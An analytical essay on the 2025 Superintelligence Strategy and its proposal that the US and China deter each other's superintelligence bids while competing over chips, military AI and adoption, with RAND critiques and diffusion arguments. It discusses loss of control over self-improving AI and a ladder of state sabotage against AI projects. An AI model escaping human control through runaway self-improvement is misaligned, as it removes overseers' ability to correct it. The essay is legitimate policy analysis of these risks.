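# Can US–China AI rivalry be confined to economic and military competition while superintelligence bids are deterred?

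## What the 2025 Superintelligence Strategy proposed

The United States and China are competing to make the best AI chips, put AI to use in their armed forces, gain the most from it economically, and own the most capable systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed that the great powers deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would go on competing over chips, military AI and the economic use of AI.

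Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and was then also advising Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a company that prepares the data others use to train their models. Wang moved to Meta in June 2025 as part of a $14.3 billion deal involving Scale, according to Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026). Having proposed deterring a race to superintelligence, he now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a November 2026 post covered by Anews in *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), he wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving," and doubted that humanity could keep control of AI that improves itself without constraint. People disagree about what counts as a bid for superintelligence, so it is unclear from the lab's name alone whether Meta is making the kind of bid he and his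 co-authors warned against.

Hendrycks explained the paper's timing later that month on the Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). AI models trained to reason were improving fast at software engineering and the sciences, and he wanted a plan to be ready when officials started looking for one. China had also come much closer to the American frontier. The year before, some had proposed a "Manhattan Project" in which the United States would build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks thought nobody could now count on the lead such a project would need.

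### Terms

Superintelligence would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use loosely for AI about as able as a typical person at intellectual work. Hendrycks told Frazier that a superintelligence would be far better than the world's experts at virtually everything, including weapons research and AI research. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

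Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in large datacentres, that companies use to train and run AI systems. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or a military. Red tape or slow government procurement, for instance, can keep a country that invents a great deal from diffusing much of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems design better AI systems without needing human researchers to keep the process going. Research in which AI only assists people doesn't count. On the podcast, Hendrycks gave an example with round numbers. If OpenAI had about 200 researchers and built one AI that did world-class AI research, it could run 100,000 copies in parallel, day and night, each at perhaps 100 times human speed. That multiplies out to the labour of ten million researchers.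 The literal figure is misleading because experiments also need compute, which copying the AI doesn't supply, but the example shows why Hendrycks and colleagues think a modest lead could become an enormous one, possibly within a year.

### The dilemma

A state close to building superintelligence will either lose control of the system or keep it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, losing control could undermine the security of all states, while keeping it could undermine the security of the state's rivals. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project without knowing which will happen.

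In the interview, Hendrycks appealed to expert authority to support his concern about loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he called the three most cited AI researchers, all think people might lose control of a process in which AI rapidly improves AI.

A superintelligence under firm control is dangerous because it could undermine nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power today can expect to survive because it could retaliate even after a first strike, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Hendrycks suggested that advanced AI might remove this capability by detecting submarines at sea or tracking mobile missile launchers on land, or that a superintelligence might design a missile defence that works. The state that owned it would then hold what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls a strategic monopoly, with even its nuclear-armed rivals at its mercy.

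Hendrycks has conceded that this is a large claim. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), the post that launched the paper online ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), he wrote that a strategic monopoly would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, and that this is a high bar. Nobody knows whether technologies that could do this are possible. On the podcast, he replied that a government would have to bet its survival on their being impossible, and that he didn't expect governments to take that bet. That seems right as a point about prudence, but it shows only that a rival would be alarmed, not how much it would risk to act on that alarm.

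*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article published in the same week as the paper, presents the argument from the American side. If China rather than the United States were close to building a self-improving superintelligence, the article argues, the United States would face an existential threat whether or not China could control it, and might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres. The article adds that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would reason the same way about an American project.

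The proposal assumes that leaders believe superintelligence is possible and fairly near. Hendrycks did not claim that they already did, but he expected that as AI systems became more impressive, more leaders would join what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", people who think very powerful AI may arrive this decade.

### Three strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues consider three other responses before giving their own.

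The hands-off strategy places no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters fear that rules would slow American companies and let China win. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the hands-off strategy would also put dangerous capabilities within reach of anyone who wanted them, including terrorists.

A moratorium would halt AI development, either immediately or when tests showed that a model had a hazardous ability such as hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would not comply. Militaries want many of the abilities that would trigger the halt, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

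The monopoly strategy is a Manhattan Project in which one state gathers its chips and researchers, builds superintelligence first and uses it to stay ahead. Hendrycks objects that the project could not be kept secret and that rivals would respond. Satellites would see the datacentre, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished. Many researchers at American laboratories also have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. A project that announces an intention to dominate other states would give them a motive to wreck it.

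*Superintelligence Strategy*'s own plan has more in common with a moratorium than this list suggests. It too would leave superintelligence unbuilt, at least for a while, but it would rely on threats rather than promises. States would still have to check on their rivals, because they can't punish a project they can't detect.

### Deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAD, a state threatens to punish an attack after it has happened, whereas under MAIM it threatens to break a rival's AI project before it is finished, so that starting one is a waste of money.

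Hendrycks and colleagues set out the available responses as a ladder, on which each rung is more visible and more dangerous than the one below:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies learn what a rival's AI projects are doing and how far they have got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly degrade the training of a model, so that it turns out worse than its makers expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
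3. Overt cyberattacks. The attacker no longer minds being noticed, and disables things that the datacentre needs in order to run, such as its power supply.
4. Physical attacks on datacentres. The authors include these but doubt that they would be necessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" on the podcast.
5. Broader hostilities. The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute merges with the wider conflict between the two powers.

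Espionage damages nothing by itself, but every higher rung depends on it. Hendrycks therefore does not want American AI companies to make themselves proof against Chinese spies, a position many people in American security policy would find odd. He thinks doing so would take years and drive away much of the workforce. He also thinks it would make the world less stable, because a rival that can see what is going on has less reason to assume the worst. He cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another inspect their territory from the air.

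*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measures that states would need to take to maintain this kind of deterrence. They should tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts. They should build datacentres far from cities, so that cutting off a datacentre's electricity does not also cut off a hospital's. Hendrycks compares this with the later Cold War idea of aiming missiles at bases and sparing cities. States should also allow some transparency into their datacentres, perhaps by having AI systems inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies.

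*Superintelligence Strategy* isn't always clear about whether it is predicting MAIM or recommending it. Its abstract states that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers. Yet Hendrycks told Frazier, in the month of publication, that he was describing where the world might be later, not saying that China was talking about anything of the sort. The wording has also changed. The executive summary in Hendrycks's launch post says states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while the paper's April 2025 text says they may *threaten* to do so and, in an answer to critics, denies advocating attacks. The later wording suits a theory of deterrence better, since a deterrent that has to be used has failed. A commenter who promoted the launch post to the forum's selected essays complained that Hendrycks and his co-authors kept presenting things they wanted to happen as things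 bound to happen. I think the paper is most fairly read as a forecast, conditional on governments coming to take superintelligence seriously, together with advice on making that forecast come true less violently.

Hendrycks allowed that states might one day lift the prohibition and let superintelligence go ahead "under more agreeable conditions", with a clear sharing of benefits or some multilateral arrangement. The proposed deterrence is aimed at a single state's attempt to develop it alone.

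### Nonproliferation

Threats work much less well on terrorists than on governments, which have territory and infrastructure to lose. The second part of the strategy is therefore to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which would be in the interest of both the United States and China. Hendrycks gives the example of biological weapons. An AI with expert knowledge of virology would be of limited interest to a superpower, which already has better weapons, but it could let a small group threaten a large state. This danger gives superpowers a reason to cooperate, but it is a poor reason for them to sabotage each other.

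*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed three kinds of controls. Governments would track high-end chips much as they track uranium, with ownership records, inspections, tamper-evident cameras in datacentres and stronger action against smuggling. Companies would protect model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, so that thieves could not copy a finished system. Developers would build in safeguards against malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

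In his launch post, Hendrycks separates denying compute to terrorists from denying it to powerful states. He calls the second "worth considering" but says the paper concentrates on the first. American controls on chip exports to China therefore fit the scheme a little awkwardly. They can serve nonproliferation by making smuggling harder, but they are also part of the competition that the scheme permits.

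### Competitiveness

Hendrycks spoke of "channeling competition" away from superintelligence and into robotics, AI chips and drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* regards rivalry in those areas as tolerable because it is less likely to suddenly overturn the balance of power. Hendrycks did not expect companies to stop voluntarily, or the United States and China to become friends.

The competitiveness chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is written mainly for Washington. For military strength, it recommends securing a supply of drones that doesn't depend on parts made by a rival. It also recommends using AI in command and control and in cyber operations, with care about how much the machines decide. For economic strength, it recommends building chip plants in the United States, which relies on Taiwan for its most advanced AI chips and could lose that supply if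 China invaded. The United States also draws many of its AI scientists from abroad, so the chapter recommends making it easier for them to immigrate. It proposes legal duties for AI agents (systems that act on a person's behalf) so that their conduct follows the spirit of existing law. For political stability, it recommends helping governments make better decisions and softening the disruption as machines take over jobs.

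Most of these measures concern diffusion, and a government could adopt them without any view about superintelligence. Chips complicate the strategy because the two powers are supposed to compete over them, keep them from terrorists, and threaten each other's if one side goes too far. A state that did well in the permitted competition would also end up with more compute, more researchers and better cyber forces, all of which a bid for superintelligence would need. The strategy therefore depends on whether two powers can leave one part of their rivalry open while closing another, a question older than AI.

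## The case for letting rivalry run in chips, weapons and commerce

Hendrycks and colleagues never set out in one place an argument for dividing the US–China rivalry in two. The pieces of one lie in their chapters on national security and deterrence, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, sharpened several of them six months later when they replied to critics. In its strongest form, the argument runs like this:

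1. States will compete over AI whatever anyone proposes, because AI adds to their military and economic strength.
2. A rival's lead in chips, weapons or commerce is costly, but a state can live with it.
3. A state can't count on surviving a rival's superintelligence, whether or not the rival keeps control of it.
4. Promises won't settle the matter, because nobody could hold the owner of a superintelligence to a promise.
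5. States will therefore take risks to stop a superintelligence bid that they wouldn't take to stop a chip plant or a fleet of drones.
6. Sabotaging a bid is much cheaper than building a superintelligence, and protecting the project from a great power would be slow and expensive.
7. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has little reason to start one.
8. Rivals can aim this threat at superintelligence bids and leave other AI work alone.

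So the great powers can deter one another from bidding for superintelligence while they go on competing over everything else.

Much of the case depends on how differently states would view an ordinary military disadvantage and a rival's superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja call many ordinary military disadvantages "costly but bearable". If the United States fields better drones, China can build more of its own. But a state facing a rival's superintelligence might never be able to catch up, because the rival could design and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They put more weight on this speed than on any particular weapon. They add that even allies of the state building superintelligence would have reason to worry, since they would also be threatened if it lost control of the system.

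A threat is credible only if carrying it out would be worth the risk to the state making it. Nobody would believe a Chinese threat to attack American datacentres because an American company was selling too much software. A threat to attack them to stop a superintelligence bid that endangered China's survival is easier to believe. On this reasoning, the permitted competition is everything except the few things states would risk a war to stop.

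Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is easy because datacentres are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block chip supply chains for months or years. A developer could fix much of this, but only by diverting time and money from staying competitive. If that is right, the permitted competition helps to keep deterrence working, because companies fighting for customers will spend on better models before they spend on protection, and so will stay open to sabotage. A government willing to fall behind commercially for a few years could escape that pressure.

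The last step in the argument, that states can threaten superintelligence bids and leave ordinary AI work alone, has the least support. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying threats to especially risky methods, above all intelligence recursion, so that developers switch to safer ones. But a state that makes such threats must also limit its own projects. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. Washington would see the sabotage as an attempt to win the ordinary competition unfairly. China could claim self-defense only if it visibly kept its own projects within the limit it was enforcing.

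Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has also put numbers on the deterrence half of the argument, for the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He sees about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China does expect this, he sees about a 60% chance that it will act to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he sees another 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three happen.

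By Delaney's estimates, each of his three steps is more likely than not to hold, but all three together probably don't. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and someone slightly more confident would get a very different answer, since three steps at 85% each give about 61%. None of the three claims is about chips, weapons or commerce, so even a much higher figure wouldn't show that states would leave those areas alone.

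### Outlet, insurance or separate interest

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the permitted competition to containment, the American policy of holding back Soviet influence during the Cold War. Containment was meant to help the United States prevail, not to relieve Soviet ambitions. Yet Hendrycks's talk of "channeling competition" suggests a safety valve for ambitions that states would otherwise direct at superintelligence. The paper's conclusion hints at the same idea, describing strategic competition as channelling great-power rivalry into greater strength and resilience, with domestic chipmaking as an example. But they don't explain why a state that was busy building chip plants would want superintelligence any less.

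Elsewhere they treat competitiveness as a national interest in its own right. In the abstract they say that states can pursue it "alongside" deterrence, and they open the competitiveness chapter by presenting it as an aim separate from survival. In an appendix they give its purpose as "Improve relative power over other states". A US gain in relative power over China is a loss for China, and that loss would seem to add to the pressure that a safety valve is supposed to relieve.

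The chapter is also partly about insurance, since it covers what would happen to the American chip supply if Taiwan fell. But on the fairest reading, Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to compete because competing benefits the country, and they think the competition is safe enough to leave alone. This position is easier to defend than the claim that competition keeps the peace, because it requires only that neither doing badly nor doing very well in the permitted competition makes a superintelligence bid much more tempting.

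Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes the competitiveness component of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy as ensuring that others don't reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say this, and that goal would defeat their strategy, which is meant to deter a rush to be first.

### What the permitted competition could do for stability

The best case that domestic chip plants would have a stabilising effect concerns Taiwan. If a blockade cut off Taiwanese chips and the United States had few plants of its own, its position in AI would start to weaken in the middle of a military crisis with China. It would have to choose quickly between fighting for Taiwan's factories and accepting a lasting disadvantage. With enough domestic plants, it could wait. This would also help AI deterrence, because Delaney thinks that attacks on American datacentres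 would seem much less outlandish to Chinese leaders if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

Secure chip supplies also make a superintelligence bid harder to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their chapter on competitiveness, worry about the same fragile supply chain that Hendrycks and Khoja list among the weaknesses a rival could exploit. Every chip plant that protects the United States from a Taiwan crisis takes some leverage away from China. Progress in the permitted competition can therefore weaken the threat of sabotage that is supposed to deter superintelligence bids. That doesn't make the plants a bad idea, since China would still have other means of sabotage.

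Chips also give a state bargaining power, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention in their case for domestic manufacturing. A state that let its AI industry decline would have little to offer in later negotiations over superintelligence except a promise not to attack others' datacentres. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI programme. They think it might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

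This suggests that close competition would be safer than lopsided competition. Delaney similarly observes that there is no fixed threshold at which the United States would become supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap between American and Chinese AI. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to face disempowerment and may see no need for sabotage. The paper advises Washington to increase American relative power, but it isn't obvious that doing so would leave the gap small enough for China to tolerate.

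The permitted competition also lets states get most of AI's benefits without needing a monopoly on it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to raise living standards as it spreads through the economy. A government already getting richer this way would have less to gain from a dangerous bid for superintelligence and much more to lose.

### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude by sketching how states might come to lift the prohibition on superintelligence. AI would make countries richer, their leaders would see more to gain from economic interdependence, and relations between the great powers would relax. States could then jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion, accepting very little risk and agreeing beforehand on how to share the benefits.

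Hendrycks and Khoja offer a more modest version. They want deterrence to hold "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better. States would rely first on spying and the threat of sabotage. Chip-location checks and AI-assisted datacentre inspections could then partly replace these. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this order is realistic because states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and wary rivals wouldn't agree to halt development without some way to detect and stop cheating. A state that refused to cooperate might change its position under pressure.

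I trust this second version more. The United States and China have traded on an enormous scale for decades while their rivalry has grown worse, so relying on prosperity to bring détente would be risky. Verification gives both sides something specific to do even if they still dislike each other.

Timing is a serious problem for either version. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. They then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply with a mutual restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. In the model, verification becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. States would therefore need to set up inspections while superintelligence still seemed some way off, when they would feel the least urgency to do so.

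The RAND researchers conclude that when AGI is close, only measures tied to what happens after it arrives may still deter cheating. The benefit-sharing in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan could be such a measure if a state caught cheating forfeited its share. Losing that share would deter a state that expected to need the others after AGI, but not one that expected to gain a strategic monopoly.

### The RAND objections and the 2025 defence

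The first substantial criticism came within days of the paper, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), also published by RAND. They doubted that the threat of sabotage would work and thought a world organised around it would be dangerous. As Mazarr later summarised the case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence on the other's progress to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the three researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

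They also argued that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try, since it might succeed.

A little notation helps to show what this argument assumes. Suppose a bid would succeed, despite sabotage, with probability *p*, and that success is worth *V* to the state making it. The project costs *c*, and if sabotage stops it, the state's other AI work suffers damage *d*. Compared with not trying, the bid is worthwhile when

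*pV* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Rehman and colleagues in effect assume that the right-hand side is small. But *V* is enormous if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that superintelligence could bring a strategic monopoly, so even a small *p* might be enough. The size of the prize makes rivals determined to stop a bid but also makes the bid more tempting.

Dividing the rivalry offers a partial answer, although Hendrycks and Khoja don't put it this way. A state that refrains from a superintelligence bid keeps its commercial models, military systems and datacentres, many of which it could lose in a serious attack. The more valuable the permitted competition is, the larger *d* becomes. This works less well for mild attacks. If hackers quietly spoil a single training run, the state still has its chips and can use them for something else or try again.

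Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the bid. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which raises *c* in the notation above and leaves less for research. It might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. And if it ignored warnings, fortified its datacentres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. In practice, Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect any state to press ahead regardless of such a response.

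This seems a reasonable defence of making threats, but the original argument needs more. If deterrence only slows superintelligence bids or makes them more careful, the great powers are still racing for superintelligence, and their rivalry has not been confined to other kinds of competition. It stays confined only if no state presses ahead, and Hendrycks and Khoja base that prediction on their judgement of how states would behave.

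They argue that any race for superintelligence would be unstable, because bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten states into rash attacks whether or not anyone had proposed deterrence. They give the same answer to the objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably see how far their rivals have got. They argue that their proposals make an existing danger more manageable by getting states to discuss what they would tolerate and to warn before they strike.

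*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lends this some support. It models the US–China race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated. In the model, cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the two states still sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the incentives worse. So does repeating the game, although repetition makes cooperation easier in many such games. Shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control, can create conditions for cooperation.

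So Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right that sabotage doesn't depend on their having proposed it. But Root's result counts against dividing the rivalry this way, because the two states in his model sabotage each other and lose growth, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat alone will be enough and economic competition can continue undisturbed. The model is very simple, so I wouldn't put much weight on it for either side.

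Other critics had compared the scheme unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Delaney and Peter Wildeford, for instance, had pointed out that retaliation would be less reliable and that a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their scheme doesn't rely on retaliation, and that the risk of losing the project deters a state even if nobody can identify the saboteur. They compare the scheme with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because China and the United States, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to respond.

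Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence, not aggression, and that the coercion comes from a state pursuing total dominance. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but until views change, a state that sabotaged a rival's AI project would look to most of the world like the aggressor.

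RAND researchers have since developed alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence on them, keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind, and make their societies and datacentres much harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. Both proposals would let ordinary competition continue, as would Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, but they differ from it on whether datacentres should be vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want datacentres to remain exposed, while Mazarr wants them dispersed and hardened. He says the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could launch a first strike without retaliation, and he wants datacentres protected for the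 same reason.

Which of them is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, with some fields of science and industry changing much more slowly than others. If so, no single moment would let one country dominate the rest, and there would be no bid worth going to war over. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller warned against assuming that whoever crosses some threshold first will inevitably dominate the world.

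Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion could make a lead of months impossible to close. They say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for recursion, and that no state can base its security on the hope that all of them are wrong. This seems to me a sound argument for worrying about recursion, but a weaker one for threatening sabotage, because a state that took the danger seriously could also spy harder, protect itself or seek an agreement.

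Mazarr sees little sign so far that either government thinks in terms of a sudden, decisive breakthrough. According to most reports he has seen on official Chinese thinking, Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and believe that putting AI to use matters as much as having the most capable model.

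## The view that adoption across the economy is the real contest

If the Chinese experts Mazarr describes are right, a country gains power mainly by using AI in its factories, offices and armed forces, and gets no decisive advantage from having the most capable system first. A government that believed this would spend its money on adoption, because a superintelligence bid would look like an expensive way to get something rivals would soon copy. With few such bids to deter, the great powers might not need many threats, such as sabotage, to keep their rivalry away from superintelligence.

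### Diffusion and the rise of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for this view in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most of the economy. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he explained that a technology has a major impact only when it reaches the people who could use it, which for a general-purpose technology means people in nearly every industry.

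In the older theory, a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and keeping the profits. Ding thinks this puts too much weight on invention. Firms take decades to work out what a general-purpose technology is good for, and they need engineers who can adapt it to their own trade. A country that trains many competent engineers will therefore spread the technology faster than a country with a few brilliant ones. Its productivity rises across the economy, and over time it becomes more powerful than its rivals. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

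Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, covers them in some detail. Britain led the first because it had many mechanical and civil engineers, some trained at evening lectures, and trade associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through many more industries. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics while American firms of every kind were learning to use computers.

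Japan is the most informative case because the two theories make different predictions about it. If dominating new industries were enough, Japan should have overtaken the United States. David Kang, one of the reviewers, objects that Japan had far too few people to do so, however quickly it adopted computers, and that it later put off needed economic reforms. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. His reply answers the point about population fairly well, but it does less to show that slow computerisation, rather than the delayed reforms, held Japan back.

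Diffusion can matter more than invention. Suppose a country's gain from AI is roughly the share of its economy that uses AI multiplied by how much more productive AI makes that share. In a hypothetical example, a country whose AI makes users 50% more productive but reaches only 10% of the economy gains 5%. A country with weaker AI that makes users 30% more productive but reaches 40% of the economy gains 12%.

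The result depends on the two productivity boosts being fairly close. If the first country's AI made its users 20 times as productive, total output would nearly triple even if nine-tenths of the economy didn't use it. This ignores bottlenecks, which would be severe. Ding's history covers technologies that gave their users large but ordinary advantages, so it can't show what would happen with a technology that gave them an enormous one.

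### What the theory asks of governments

Daniel Drezner, another of the reviewers, finds the theory persuasive about the past but hard to act on. His first objection is that nobody can be sure in advance which inventions will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea from patents, by counting how many different fields refer to a technology. Drezner's second objection is a bigger problem for anyone hoping the theory will restrain governments. If technologies take decades to spread, the balance of power starts to shift decades before anyone sees it, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

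A superintelligence bid, by contrast, promises results within a few years. A leader who half believes in both adoption and superintelligence may find the faster route more attractive, even if the evidence for the slower one is better.

So even if Ding is right about what makes countries powerful, that alone won't confine the rivalry to economic and military competition, because governments act on what they believe. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding criticizes American policymakers for believing the older theory. He thinks they are fixated on stopping cutting-edge inventions from leaking to China, when the United States is already well placed to win the contest over diffusion. He would have them fund technical training and stop turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

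### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not treat superintelligence as an exception to what Ding has written about electricity. They offer the essay as an alternative to the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it could still transform the economy. They use the word as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

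*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a talk at the World Bank, distinguishes three stages that people often run together: invention, innovation and diffusion. A new large language model is an invention. A code editor built on the model is an innovation because it turns a capability into a product. Diffusion begins when people use the product to make simple apps of their own, and goes further as they adapt their work to it. Each stage has its own delays. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and points out that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

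Most measures of who is ahead in the US–China AI rivalry compare models. If Narayanan is right, a country could lead on every test of its models and still get less from AI than its rival. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI policy, summarises its forecast as saying that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions can keep people in control. On that forecast, neither the strategic monopoly nor the loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues fear is likely to arrive suddenly, and a state that sabotaged its rival's datacentres would risk war to stop a gradual change much like electrification.

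This view depends mostly on the prediction that AI will keep spreading through products and habits, as other technologies did. Everyone can agree that it has spread this way so far, but Hendrycks and colleagues worry that this pattern could change.

### China's AI Plus policy

China's main policy on AI in the economy is in line with Ding's argument. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative*, which instructs every ministry and province to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The targets are for "smart terminals" and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

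Much of the document concerns the unglamorous work that Ding thinks decides these contests. It calls for AI education at every level of schooling, AI skills training for workers, and national bases where companies can try out applications. It recommends that universities consider giving students course credit for contributing to open-source software. It also calls for rules that tolerate some failure, so that organisations are willing to experiment.

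The targets are less impressive than they look. The sentence that sets them gives no denominator for the 70% figure. The State Council's examples of smart terminals include AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars, household devices and wearables, so China could get a long way towards 90% as people replaced their old phones. A factory that bought AI-equipped laptops but otherwise changed nothing would presumably help to meet the target without becoming more productive. Victor Seow, a historian who also reviewed Ding's book, asks how states know whether a technology has taken hold, and whose measures they rely on. Provincial officials who have to meet a percentage target have an obvious reason to choose generous measures.

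Beijing has followed the policy with more detailed plans. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, call for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, alongside specialised models covering every industrial sector. They also commit the government to selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The *Implementation Opinions* for the energy sector, also translated by CSET, run to 2030 and cover uses such as predicting equipment failures, balancing renewable power and replacing people in dangerous coal-mining jobs. These plans set out where officials should promote AI, but they can't show how far adoption has progressed.

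The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing* describes a week that an American delegation spent there in late 2025. Its members toured an advanced factory and rode in driverless taxis for nearly an hour. Those who knew Waymo, the American equivalent, thought the Chinese taxis gave a better ride. The author called deployment "the ultimate success metric" and concluded that China was deploying AI faster than the United States, where companies spent too much time worrying about who would reach AGI first.

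Ding and the Atlantic Council agree that the contest is over adoption but disagree about who is winning. Ding looks at how widely an economy spreads engineering skills and how readily ordinary businesses take up software, and finds the United States ahead on both. The Atlantic Council's delegation saw robots and taxis in Beijing and a factory chosen for visitors, and gave no figures. Such a tour is weak evidence, since a visitor to Japan in the 1980s would also have seen impressive electronics. To settle the matter, statisticians would have to ask firms in both countries the same questions about what they use AI for and how often, because a count of smart devices in China can't be compared with a survey of firms in the United States, however precise each is.

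### American adoption and export policy

The American government also has an adoption policy, although it uses the language of a race. *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, identifies slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, as a bottleneck. It proposes places where companies can test AI under lighter rules, and calls for American firms to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and applications. Exports matter for diffusion because countries that build on American systems are likely to keep buying them. The Atlantic Council's author expects much of this competition to depend on cost, and warns of a repeat of Huawei's success in telecoms, when Western suppliers offered an expensive alternative to Chinese equipment that was already widely used.

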